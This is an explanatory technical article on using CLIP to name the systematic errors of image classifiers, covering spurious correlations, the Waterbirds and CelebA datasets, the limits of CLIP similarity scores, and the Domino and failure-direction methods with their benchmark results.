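# Naming a classifier's errors with CLIP: methods, tests and the reliability of the scores

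## How CLIP compares images with words, and what it means to name an error

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Developers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on pictures not used in training. Accuracy does not show which pictures the classifier gets wrong. A classifier with 95% accuracy may be wrong on a random scatter of pictures, or it may be wrong on most pictures of one recognisable kind and right on almost all others. The second situation is common, and a developer who can name the kind can try to reduce the errors, for instance by collecting more such pictures.

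People used to name a classifier's errors by looking through the misclassified images themselves. Methods that automate part of this work appeared soon after OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. CLIP places images and text in one vector space, so it can score how closely a word matches an image. A program can then compare thousands of words with the misclassified images and propose the best match, but how far to trust that word depends on what the score measures.

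### Why errors cluster

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. By its definition, a classifier does worse on a slice when its accuracy inside the slice is lower than its accuracy outside by more than a margin ε. Such a slice is called an error slice. The margin depends on the application, and was ten points in the paper's experiments with trained classifiers. Without a margin, about half of all arbitrarily drawn groups would qualify by chance.

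The same paper surveys reported failures and distinguishes several reasons why errors gather in slices. Some kinds of picture, such as photographs taken at night, are rare in the training data, and some are mislabeled more often than the rest. The reason that matters most here is correlation. A class tends to appear together with something else, and the classifier learns to use that other thing. For example, classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have relied on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors typically insert as treatment. Such a classifier often fails on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

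The drain is a case of spurious correlation, in which an attribute is associated with a class in the training data but does not truly predict it. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) gives the example of waterbirds and water backgrounds, where the classifier does worse when the bird is on land. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines an attribute a and a class y as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the class in the training data. This definition concerns only the data, and a trained classifier may rely on only some of the attributes that satisfy it. A method may therefore explain an error by an attribute that satisfies the definition but that the classifier does not use.

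### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most tests of naming methods need a dataset where the right answer is already known. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or natural lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). Every waterbird "on land" is therefore in a forest. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024) both list the resulting group sizes.

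| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

In the training column, bird type is strongly correlated with background. Waterbirds make up 23% of all training images, but 85% of those with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background.

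Developers usually look for errors in the validation set, which is held out from training. Sagawa and colleagues balanced this set, unlike the training set, so that half the birds of each class appear on each background. This makes Waterbirds easier for naming methods than most real data would be. If the validation set had kept the training set's 5% rate, it would contain about 13 waterbirds in a forest instead of 133, and a method would have to find a word for the error using only those of the 13 that the classifier got wrong.

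CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is closer to the ordinary case. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is whether the person is male. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. The validation set is similarly unbalanced, with 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men.

Both datasets label the groups, which allows a stricter measure than average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the labelled group the classifier handles worst. If a classifier gets 88 of 90 waterbirds on water right but only 4 of 10 waterbirds in a forest, its average accuracy is 92% and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% on average against 60.0% for the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% against 41.1% on CelebA. (The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set; an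 unweighted average over the balanced test images would be lower.) When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the Waterbirds average was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

### How CLIP works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns text into a vector with the same number of entries (512 in one common version). CLIP then scales every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

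The CLIP similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In two dimensions, for example, an image at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with a text at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.6 with a text at (1, 0).

Training is contrastive, meaning that it sets true pairs against false ones. Each step takes a batch of N images and their N captions, computes all N × N similarities, and adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities of true pairs and lower the other N² − N. It does this by treating each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, treating each caption as one with the N images as options, and averaging the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

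The same comparison lets CLIP classify pictures without any labelled examples of the task, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes one text per class, encodes the texts and the picture, and picks the class whose text is closest to the picture. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, this gave 76.2% accuracy, matching an earlier classifier trained on the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. Wording affects the results, both for class names and for candidate names for errors. CLIP's training texts were seldom single words, and a bare word can be ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine), so users usually put the class name in a sentence such as "A photo of a crane." On ImageNet, this change alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

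### What a similarity does not measure

A zero-shot classifier outputs probabilities, but each one is relative to the other texts the user supplied. The classifier multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, takes the exponential, and divides by the total over all texts. If the scale is 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues set, and a picture has similarity 0.26 to "a photo of a waterbird" and 0.24 to "a photo of a landbird", the waterbird text gets a probability of 88%. Adding a third text, "a photo of a forest", with similarity 0.27 lowers the waterbird text's probability to 26%, although its similarity to the picture has not changed.

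The raw similarity is no better as a probability. Adding the same constant to every similarity in a batch would not change the training loss, so the loss does not tie a given value to a given degree of fit. In practice the values fall in a narrow range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports similarities from roughly 0 to 0.4, with none negative. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 0.20 over pairs of images and class descriptions, and 0.26 where the description was right. The median gap between the right description and the highest-scoring wrong one was 0.005. Gaps this small are easily reversed. On pictures of five kinds of insect, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 57.0% when the researchers added the names of 95 other classes to choose from, without adding any pictures.

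A fixed cut-off on the similarity score is an unreliable test of whether a concept is present in an image. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) tried a cut-off of 0.3 on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A factual description scored 0.28 and failed, while a second description scored 0.31 and passed. According to *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which used CLIP to search for driving scenes, no single threshold works because the range of scores shifts with the wording of the query. Scores also aren't comparable between models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared text-only encoders on one set of sentence pairs that people had also rated for similarity. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (Gambetti and Han, 2026) points out that a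 similarity score can rank the right text first and still be useless as an absolute measure of fit. It attributes part of the problem to the modality gap, an offset between the regions that images and texts occupy in the vector space.

Ranking also has a weakness, one that matters more for naming errors. In *Challenges of Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested how well CLIP-type models pick out the true texts for an image from among 100 false ones. They scored the results by average precision, which reaches 100 when all the true texts come first. One CLIP model scored 94.8 when the false texts were captions of random other images. The score fell to 28.1 when the false texts were the image's own captions with one noun swapped for an object not in the picture. It fell further, to 4.5, when the true text was a plain label such as "a photo of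 a dog", which means a short true text usually ranked below a longer one with a mistake in it. Similarity also tended to rise with the area an object covered in the picture, though the correlation was weak (0.34).

A high similarity between a word and an image does not mean that the named thing is in the image. A phrase may score higher than a correct single word because it is more detailed, and an object that caused the errors may score low because it is small. Associations that CLIP learned from its training data can also raise the score of a word whose object is absent. Some of these distortions shrink when the same word is compared across different images, because anything that raises the word's similarity to every image raises it for both the errors and the successes.

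### From a pile of errors to a word

The methods for naming errors differ a good deal in detail but follow roughly the same course:

1. Run the classifier on labelled held-out images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Form a group from them, either all the errors in one class or a cluster of similar images.
3. Obtain candidate words, from a fixed list or from captions that another model writes for the images.
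4. Score each candidate by its CLIP similarity to the group, often in comparison with correctly classified images.
5. Report the candidates with the best scores.

The images have to be held out because a large classifier can memorise its training set. The Waterbirds classifiers with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on test images scored 100% on the training images of every group, so there were no training errors to collect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that minority groups often had perfect accuracy in training but consistently poor accuracy afterwards.

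Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, applied a variant of this procedure to classifiers of dog breeds and military vehicles. They encoded all the test images with a CLIP-type model, subtracted the average vector of each class to shift the emphasis from the dog or vehicle to its surroundings, and clustered the resulting vectors. Instead of scoring candidates, they gave ten images from each cluster to a generative model, GPT-5 mini, and asked for the five most important things the images had in common. Their clusters contain both right and wrong predictions, so a cluster with a clear description is an error slice only if its accuracy is also low. On the military images, the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. The paper calls this approach "slice-then-tag", in contrast to "tag-then-slice", in which a model labels the images with a set of attributes before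 the search for weak groups begins.

A common measure of how well a candidate's scores separate errors from successes is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn member of one group scores above a randomly drawn member of the other. Suppose three misclassified images have similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 to "forest", and three correctly classified ones have 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20. The misclassified image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.22 against 0.24), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 means no separation. The AUROC uses only the order of the scores, which suits CLIP similarities because their absolute level means so little. The direction of the comparison matters, however, because the same six scores would give 0.11 if the AUROC measured how often the correctly classified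 image scores higher.

### Three questions to ask of a name

Suppose a classifier gets 60 of the 266 waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set wrong, 53 of them in a forest and 7 on water. It gets the other 206 right, 80 in a forest and 126 on water. A naming method proposes "forest" as the name for the errors.

Here the name describes 53 of the 60 misclassified images, or 88%. Checking this requires looking at the images or their labels, because the similarity is not enough to determine this, for the reasons above.

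The second test is whether the word separates the errors from the correctly classified images. A forest is present in 39% of the successes, so forests are more than twice as common among the errors. The word "bird" would pass the first test but fail this one, because it fits all 266 images. A word can also separate the errors to some extent without describing them. "Zoo", for example, might have a slightly higher similarity to the errors than to the successes even if none of the pictures contains a zoo.

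Neither percentage shows whether the forest background causes the errors. If the forest pictures also happened to be darker, "dark" would describe and separate the errors about as well, and the classifier might be responding to either. The birds in Waterbirds are cut-outs, so one can check directly by pasting the 53 birds onto a lake, running the classifier again and counting how many answers change. Even a large change would not show whether the errors came from the presence of forest or the absence of water. The classifier may have learned that water means waterbird, in which case a car park would cause as many errors as a forest. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in a footnote to *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* that their keywords name the opposite of the biased concept, such as "man" for a hair classifier that associates blond hair with women.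 Every background without water in Waterbirds is a forest, so tests on the dataset's own images cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that, across this whole family of methods, the words relate only indirectly to the source of the error, because they come from an auxiliary model with no connection to the classifier's internal workings. In the basic procedure, the naming step receives only a record of which images the classifier got right and wrong. So if two classifiers failed on the same 60 birds for different reasons, their errors would get the same name.

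## Domino: grouping errors and choosing a phrase from a fixed list

Before Domino, methods that searched unlabelled images for error slices grouped the images and left people to name the groups. One such method, George, was introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). It clusters the vectors that the classifier computes for the images of one class and treats each cluster as a hidden subclass. Developers can then retrain the classifier to do better on its worst cluster. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searched the classifier's vectors for a compact region with a high average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are). The region had a minimum size, which prevented the search from returning only a few images with high loss. On a classifier that predicted gender from faces, the first region held faces in profile and the second mostly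 young children, but the researchers had to look at the images to learn this.

Eyuboglu and colleagues' Domino groups errors using CLIP's vectors instead of the classifier's, which also lets it look up a phrase for each group. It needs only predictions from the classifier, so it also works on models available only through an online service.

*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of Domino on a standard ImageNet classifier used as a car detector, which made 155 mistakes on 50,000 validation images. One group that Domino returned consisted mostly of missed cars, and its highest-scoring phrases suggested that the photographs were taken from inside a car. Other groups contained racing cars, police vehicles and vintage trucks, and one contained images with nothing apparent in common.

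### Grouping the images

Domino first computes a CLIP vector for every validation image and, to save time, compresses it to 128 numbers. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a standard model for clustering. This model assumes that each vector came from one of several bell-shaped clouds, and the fit estimates the centre and spread of each cloud. Domino's version is "error-aware" because each cloud also has its own distribution of true classes and of predicted classes. Write zᵢ for the vector of image i, yᵢ for its true class, ŷᵢ for the classifier's prediction, and Sⱼ for membership of group j. The fit maximises

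ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to group j. The other three factors are the probabilities that a member of the group has this vector, this true class and this prediction. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how strongly each image belongs to each group and re-estimating the groups from those memberships.

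The weight γ sets how much the classes and predictions count relative to the image's appearance. With γ = 0, the model clusters by appearance alone. Suppose a waterbird misclassified as a landbird could belong to either of two equally large groups, both made up entirely of waterbirds. The classifier calls 30% of the birds in group A landbirds, and 90% of those in group B. The image's vector is 1,000 times more probable in group A than in group B. With γ = 1, the prediction favours B by a factor of only 3, so the image goes to A. With γ = 10, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the image goes to B.

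A high γ therefore gathers errors together, at the risk of grouping images that have little in common. A low γ groups images that look alike, but the groups may contain few errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a γ of 10 in their experiments, and 20 and 40 in the online walkthrough. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that a γ of 10 produced groups without any errors on two strong ImageNet classifiers. They settled on 40 because the groups lost coherence at higher values. A developer who does not yet know what the errors have in common can only judge the setting by looking at the groups.

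The mixture has 25 groups, many of them full of correct predictions. Domino keeps the groups where the distribution of predicted classes differs most from the distribution of true classes, measured by the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. If the classifier labels 90% of a group of waterbirds as landbirds, the group scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. However, a group with equal numbers of misclassified waterbirds and misclassified landbirds would score 0, although every prediction in it is wrong. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting the fit from groups that each consist almost entirely of one combination of true and predicted class.

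### Choosing the phrase

For each remaining group, Domino averages the CLIP vectors of the images, weighted by how strongly each belongs, to get the group's prototype. It then subtracts the prototype of the most common class in the group, which favours phrases that fit the group better than they fit the class as a whole. Finally, it takes the dot product of the result with the text vector t of every phrase on a list and returns the phrase with the largest value:

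name = argmaxₜ t · (z̄_group − z̄_class)

The list of phrases is fixed in advance, independently of the errors. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia into the phrase "a photo of [word]". For CelebA, they wrote thirty templates with blanks, such as one describing a photo of a woman with the adjective left out. They used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate 100,000 phrases from the templates, and kept the 10,000 that BERT scored as most plausible.

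Domino sets no minimum score, so it always returns the phrase with the largest dot product, even if that score is low. If the right phrase isn't on the list, the user gets the highest-scoring phrase that is. That phrase may be close in meaning, such as "trees" for "forest", or it may have no visible connection to the images. A list of single words also can't describe a slice that needs two words, and a single word can rarely express an absence, such as a waterbird without water.

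Gao and colleagues used Domino to describe groups of images from six ImageNet classes, including bananas, brooms and lemons, and published the full output. For each group, Domino chose from 250,000 candidate phrases, most of them built from templates that contained the class name. The chosen phrases included "a photo of setup by banana", "a photo of neutron star banana" and "a photo of activist david broom". The researchers judged 61.6% of them to be nonsensical or unrelated to the class.

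They then replaced the list with captions that another model wrote for the images in each group, which cut the share to 33.3%. Many of the remaining failures were sensible sentences that left out the relevant object, such as one about three oranges and an apple for a group of lemons. The images in some groups may have had nothing in common, in which case no list could have contained the right phrase. A user can't tell from the output whether a group has no common feature or the list lacks the right phrase.

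### A benchmark of planted slices

To measure how often a method misses a slice, researchers need classifiers whose weaknesses they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained such classifiers on data altered so that each would probably fail on a chosen group. They kept the cases where the classifier did fail, which gave 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a classifier and a planted slice. The settings cover photographs, chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of electrical activity in the brain).

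| Planted slice | What the researchers did to the training data | Photographs | Chest X-rays | EEGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Cut a subclass down to 1–10% of its class | 177 | 15 | 10 |
| Correlation | Made the class correlate with another attribute (coefficient 0.2 to 0.8) | 520 | 176 | 10 |
| Noisy label | Gave 1–30% of a subclass wrong labels | 287 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | | 984 | 221 | 30 |

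In one example from the walkthrough, Eyuboglu and colleagues sampled CelebA so that wearing a necktie had a correlation of 0.8 with wearing glasses, then trained a classifier to detect neckties. The classifier wrongly predicted a tie for about half of the people who wore glasses but no tie, compared with about 1% of all people without a tie.

Domino ranks the images in a group by how strongly they belong to it, and the score, precision-at-10, is the share of the top ten that belong to the planted slice. In the necktie example, all ten people wore glasses and no tie, so the score was 1. When a method returns several groups, only the one that best matches the planted slice counts. Konforti and colleagues still used this measure in 2026, with Domino, George and Spotlight among their baselines.

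The measure is lenient in two ways. A group scores 1 if its top ten images all belong to the slice, even if it misses hundreds of the slice's other images. The measure also uses the true slice labels to pick the best-matching group, whereas a developer who receives ten groups has to work out which of them to trust.

Trained classifiers also complicate scoring because they can have weak spots that nobody planted. If a method finds one of these instead of the planted slice, the benchmark counts it as a failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also created settings that replaced the real classifier with simulated predictions. They drew these at random, with lower accuracy inside the planted slice than outside it, so the planted slice was very likely the only one to find.

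### How often it worked

Domino found 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. The Domino team's summary on the SAIL Blog, *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, acknowledges that the method "still fails to recover over 60% of coherent slices".

For photographs, the researchers also checked the names, counting a success when the top phrase contained the slice's true name or a dictionary synonym. Domino succeeded in 34.7% of rare settings, 41.0% of correlation settings and 39.0% of noisy-label settings. The name was in the top ten phrases in 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% of them, respectively. With thousands of phrases to choose from, guessing would almost never succeed. This test may be slightly too strict, since it would count "trees" for "forest" as a failure. Still, in more than 40% of the settings of each type, a user who read all ten phrases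 would not have found the right one.

The same paper tested separately what CLIP and the mixture model contributed. To test CLIP, the researchers kept the grouping method fixed and replaced CLIP with BiT, a model trained on labelled images without any text. With simulated predictions on photographs, CLIP reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.570, 9 percentage points above BiT. With trained classifiers, the two did equally well. The walkthrough and the SAIL Blog both report the 9-point advantage of vectors trained with text, but neither mentions that it disappeared with trained classifiers. For trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP's demonstrated contribution is therefore the naming, which BiT cannot do because it has no text encoder. Both CLIP and BiT beat the classifier's own vectors, which George and Spotlight normally use, by nearly 15 points.

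The second comparison kept the CLIP vectors and changed the grouping method. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model scored 0.639, about twice the score of George, the next best. On correlation slices, it scored lower than a baseline that does no clustering. That baseline makes one group for each combination of true and predicted class, which corresponds to one cell of the confusion matrix.

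The Waterbirds example from the previous section shows why this can work. The classifier misclassified 60 waterbirds, 53 of them in a forest. Ten images drawn at random from those 60 would include 8.8 forest birds on average, for an expected precision-at-10 of 0.88. When a classifier relies heavily on a spurious attribute, most of its errors in a class belong to the same slice, so grouping them adds little. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, or 57%.

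### X-rays and brain recordings

CLIP learned from images on the internet and probably represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained replacements. For chest X-rays, they used ConVIRT, a CLIP-like method that learns from pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. For EEGs, they adapted CLIP's training to 6,254 recordings with neurologists' reports.

With simulated predictions on X-rays, the report-trained ConVIRT vectors gave a mean precision-at-10 of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. With trained classifiers, the classifier's own vectors did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but about as well as the report-trained ones on correlation slices. The researchers expected the latter, because a classifier that relies on a chest drain has to represent the drain internally. On EEGs with simulated predictions, report-trained vectors scored 0.697, compared with 0.532 for a seizure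 classifier's vectors. This EEG comparison used only 30 settings, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

The candidate phrases here were whole doctors' reports, 159,830 for X-rays and 41,258 for EEGs. The paper gives examples of the results but no success rates. In three EEG settings, the seizure detector did worse on young patients, and the reports that Domino ranked highest mentioned a young age. But each report contains many statements about a patient, so a reader has to compare several reports to find the statement they share.

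### From planted slices to real errors

A planted slice comes from a dataset's labels, so it always has a name and a known cause, whereas real errors may have no common name or several causes. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that tests like Domino's mostly plant a single slice per classifier, which makes the task easier. They planted up to three per classifier and counted a slice as found only if a method's groups covered most of it.

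Domino found 64% of the planted slices in artificial pictures of simple shapes, but 38% in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, even though the researchers had relaxed the criteria. The share it found fell as they planted more slices. The researchers planted the slices by mislabelling training images, and they leave open whether the resulting weak spots resemble natural ones.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested Domino's groups on errors that nobody had planted. They showed groups of COCO images to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought the classifier did worse. The researchers then collected images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino's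 groups, 73% were correct, against 35% of those based on random samples of errors. This is good evidence for the grouping step, but it does not test Domino's phrases, because the students never saw them.

The study also found no significant association between how many images in a group fitted a description and whether the description was correct about the classifier. Plumb and colleagues explain how a description can fit a group well and still be wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and the user will conclude that the classifier fails whenever people stand near a zebra. Raising γ makes this mistake more likely, since it separates the errors from the correctly classified images that resemble them. A user can catch the mistake by measuring accuracy on all images that match the phrase.

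Gao and colleagues made this check for Domino's own phrases. For each phrase that made sense, they retrieved matching pictures from a large web collection and ran the classifier on 50 of them. The stronger of their two classifiers failed on 8.6% of these pictures, which they describe as close to the baseline. Its error rate on ImageNet was higher, at 11.47%, but ImageNet's scoring is stricter because it also counts as wrong answers that name another object in the picture.

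A fairer comparison is with plain photographs of the same objects from the same web collection, on which the classifier failed only 1.33% of the time. The pictures matching Domino's phrases were harder than these. The difference was smaller for the weaker classifier, which failed on 20.44% of the pictures matching Domino's phrases and 15.7% of the plain photographs. People who could test a description and revise it after seeing the results found descriptions with failure rates of 28.47% and 56.93%.

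Domino groups images by how they look and how the classifier labelled them, so even a group with a correct description and a high error rate may mix errors with different causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead require that the errors in a group be "wrong for the same reason". They estimate how much removing each training image would change the loss on each test image, and they group test images that depend on the training data in similar ways. Their method outperformed earlier ones on dcbench, a public benchmark that includes 984 of the Domino team's classifiers. The method explains a group by showing training examples, but does not name it.

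## Failure directions: captions scored against a line between right and wrong

Domino sorts images into groups and looks for a phrase near the average of each group. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) instead fit one flat boundary for each class in CLIP's space, which separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones as well as possible. A caption scores well as a name for the errors if its embedding points towards the misclassified side.

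### Fitting the boundary

The boundary comes from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two sets of points. It takes the CLIP vectors of a class's held-out images, each marked +1 if the classifier got it right and −1 if not, and gives every image x a decision value:

h(x) = w · x + b

Training picks the vector w and the number b so that the +1 images get positive values and the −1 images negative ones, with as wide a margin between them as possible. Some images usually end up on the wrong side, and a constant sets the penalty for each. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the correctly classified side, so −w is the failure direction. An image with a negative decision value is "flagged" as a likely error.

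Jain and colleagues give errors and successes equal total weight. Otherwise, for a classifier that is 90% accurate, an SVM that flagged no errors would be right 90% of the time.

They also tried other vectors in place of CLIP's. With the classifier's own vectors, the SVM ranked images much as the classifier's confidence did. With vectors from Inception, a network trained on labelled images without text, it did only slightly worse than with CLIP. So, as with Domino, CLIP's main contribution is making it possible to name the errors.

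### Scoring a caption

Each class has a reference caption, a plain description that is true of every image in the class, such as "a photo of a person". The candidates add details to it, as in "a photo of a person with a moustache". If r is the text vector of the reference caption and c that of a candidate, the candidate's score is h(d), where

d = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

Dividing by the length ‖c − r‖ normalises the difference, so that only its direction counts. The number b is the same for every caption, so the ranking depends only on the angle between w and the change from r to c. The caption with the lowest score is the name for the errors, and the one with the highest score describes the images that the classifier finds easy. (The paper's appendix writes the rule for errors with a maximum, but its own signs call for a minimum.)

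The rule assumes that the difference between two text vectors represents the added detail. *DOS* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives some support for this. When its researchers added the difference between "Arctic" and "desert" to the vector for "a camel", the generated picture kept the camel but changed the desert to an arctic scene. Because the SVM's boundary comes from images, the rule also assumes that a detail shifts text vectors in roughly the same direction as it shifts image vectors.

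Normalising stops captions from scoring higher just because they lie further from the reference. But it also discards the size of the difference, which shows whether the caption added anything. Suppose CLIP's space had two dimensions, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The moustache caption differs from the reference by (−0.30, 0.10), and a rewording, "a picture of a person", differs by (−0.02, 0.005).

| Caption | Score without normalising | Score with normalising | Normalised score if the first number rises by 0.02 |
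|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a person with a moustache" | −0.30 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| "a picture of a person" | −0.02 | −0.97 | 0 |

After normalising, the rewording scores higher than the moustache as a name for the errors, although it adds no information. Its score is also fragile, since a shift of 0.02 removes it entirely but hardly changes the moustache's. In general, noise of size ε in c − r can turn its direction by an angle of about ε / ‖c − r‖, so the captions closest to the reference have the least reliable scores.

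If c equals r, the formula divides by zero, and one of the paper's tests includes a candidate very close to r. Jain and colleagues made the 297 candidate captions for that test by combining three adjectives, three nouns and 33 descriptive phrases, counting "none" as both an adjective and a phrase. One of the captions is "a photo of a person", which is the reference caption without its full stop. A minimum distance from the reference would exclude such candidates, but the rule does not set one.

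### Measuring how consistent the errors are

An SVM's fit to its own training images is weak evidence of a real pattern, because in 512 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 256 points perfectly, whatever their labels. The paper's ImageNet experiment has about that many held-out images per class. Jain and colleagues therefore use cross-validation: they train the SVM on half the images, test it on the other half, then swap the halves. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors the SVM flags and the share of successes it leaves unflagged. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

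They treat this score as a measure of how consistent the errors are. In CelebA, they planted a link between age and gender at several strengths, and the score rose as the link got stronger. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, the score rose as they removed more of one kind of picture from the training set. When they removed the same share of one kind of picture from each class, the classes with higher scores had more of their errors on the kind that had been reduced.

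A developer can use the score to decide whether a class deserves a caption. Domino offers no comparable test. A score near 50% may mean that the errors are random, that there are too few to learn from, that CLIP doesn't represent what they share, or that they are of several kinds that no single boundary can separate from the successes. A high score means that the errors share something, but the list may have no caption for it. The score is also slightly too high, because the researchers also use it to choose the SVM's penalty constant.

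### Tests with planted weaknesses

For the main CelebA test, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to tell "old" faces from "young" ones. The training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The classifier was right on about 90% of faces in the two common groups, but on only 54% of old women and 57% of young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of the images the SVMs flagged.

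The group accuracies imply that old women and young men account for only about 70% of the classifier's errors, so the flagged images are more uniform than the errors. A flat boundary that follows gender will flag many old women whom the classifier got right and miss some old men whom it got wrong. This makes the SVM less accurate at identifying individual errors, but it helps to name what most of them share.

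The balanced validation set made the task easier, as it does in Waterbirds. When the researchers repeated the test with a validation set that had the training set's four-to-one imbalance, the SVMs still identified the rare gender better than the classifier's confidence did.

The captions gave the right gender but the wrong age. For misclassified faces in the "old" class, the top three captions all began "a photo of a young woman" and went on to mention an oval face, heavy makeup or brown hair, although the dataset labels all these faces as old. This is probably because the SVM for this class compares old faces only with one another, and those that look younger are more likely to be misclassified. The word "young" would then distinguish the misclassified faces from the rest of the class without describing them accurately.

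On the same faces, Domino returned phrases such as "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of a compelling man". Jain and colleagues attribute such narrow phrases to Domino's rule of choosing the phrase closest to a group's average. But Domino chose from phrases written by a language model, while Jain and colleagues built their list almost entirely from CelebA's 40-odd labelled attributes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

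CIFAR-100 allowed a test with a known right answer. It has 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses, such as beavers and dolphins among the aquatic mammals. The researchers removed 75% of the training images for one subclass in each broad class, then trained a classifier to recognise the broad classes. For each class, they ranked five captions, one per subclass. The caption for the reduced subclass came first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%, compared with 20% and 40% by chance.

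This is far better than chance, but the test was easy in two respects. The right caption was always one of only five options, whereas Domino had to choose from thousands of phrases. The researchers also removed pictures from the subclass on which an ordinary classifier already did worst, so the captions may partly reflect a weakness that existed before the removal.

### One direction for each class

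All these tests plant one weakness per class, which suits a method that finds one direction per class. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) compared failure directions with Domino and its own method on datasets with one or more weaknesses per class, using precision-at-10, the measure from Domino's benchmark. On Waterbirds, failure directions scored 0.9 and Domino 1.0. On CelebA's hair-colour task, failure directions scored 0.7 and Domino 0.9.

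On NICO++, a set of photographs in which each class had five weak slices, failure directions scored only 0.19, compared with 0.24 to 0.27 for Domino and 0.56 to 0.62 for FACTS. The score is low almost entirely because the method is limited to one direction per class. It produces one ranked list per class, and the same top ten images are scored against all five slices, so the average over the slices cannot exceed 0.2. A score of 0.19 means that about 95% of the top images belonged to some weak slice, but the method could not tell the slices apart.

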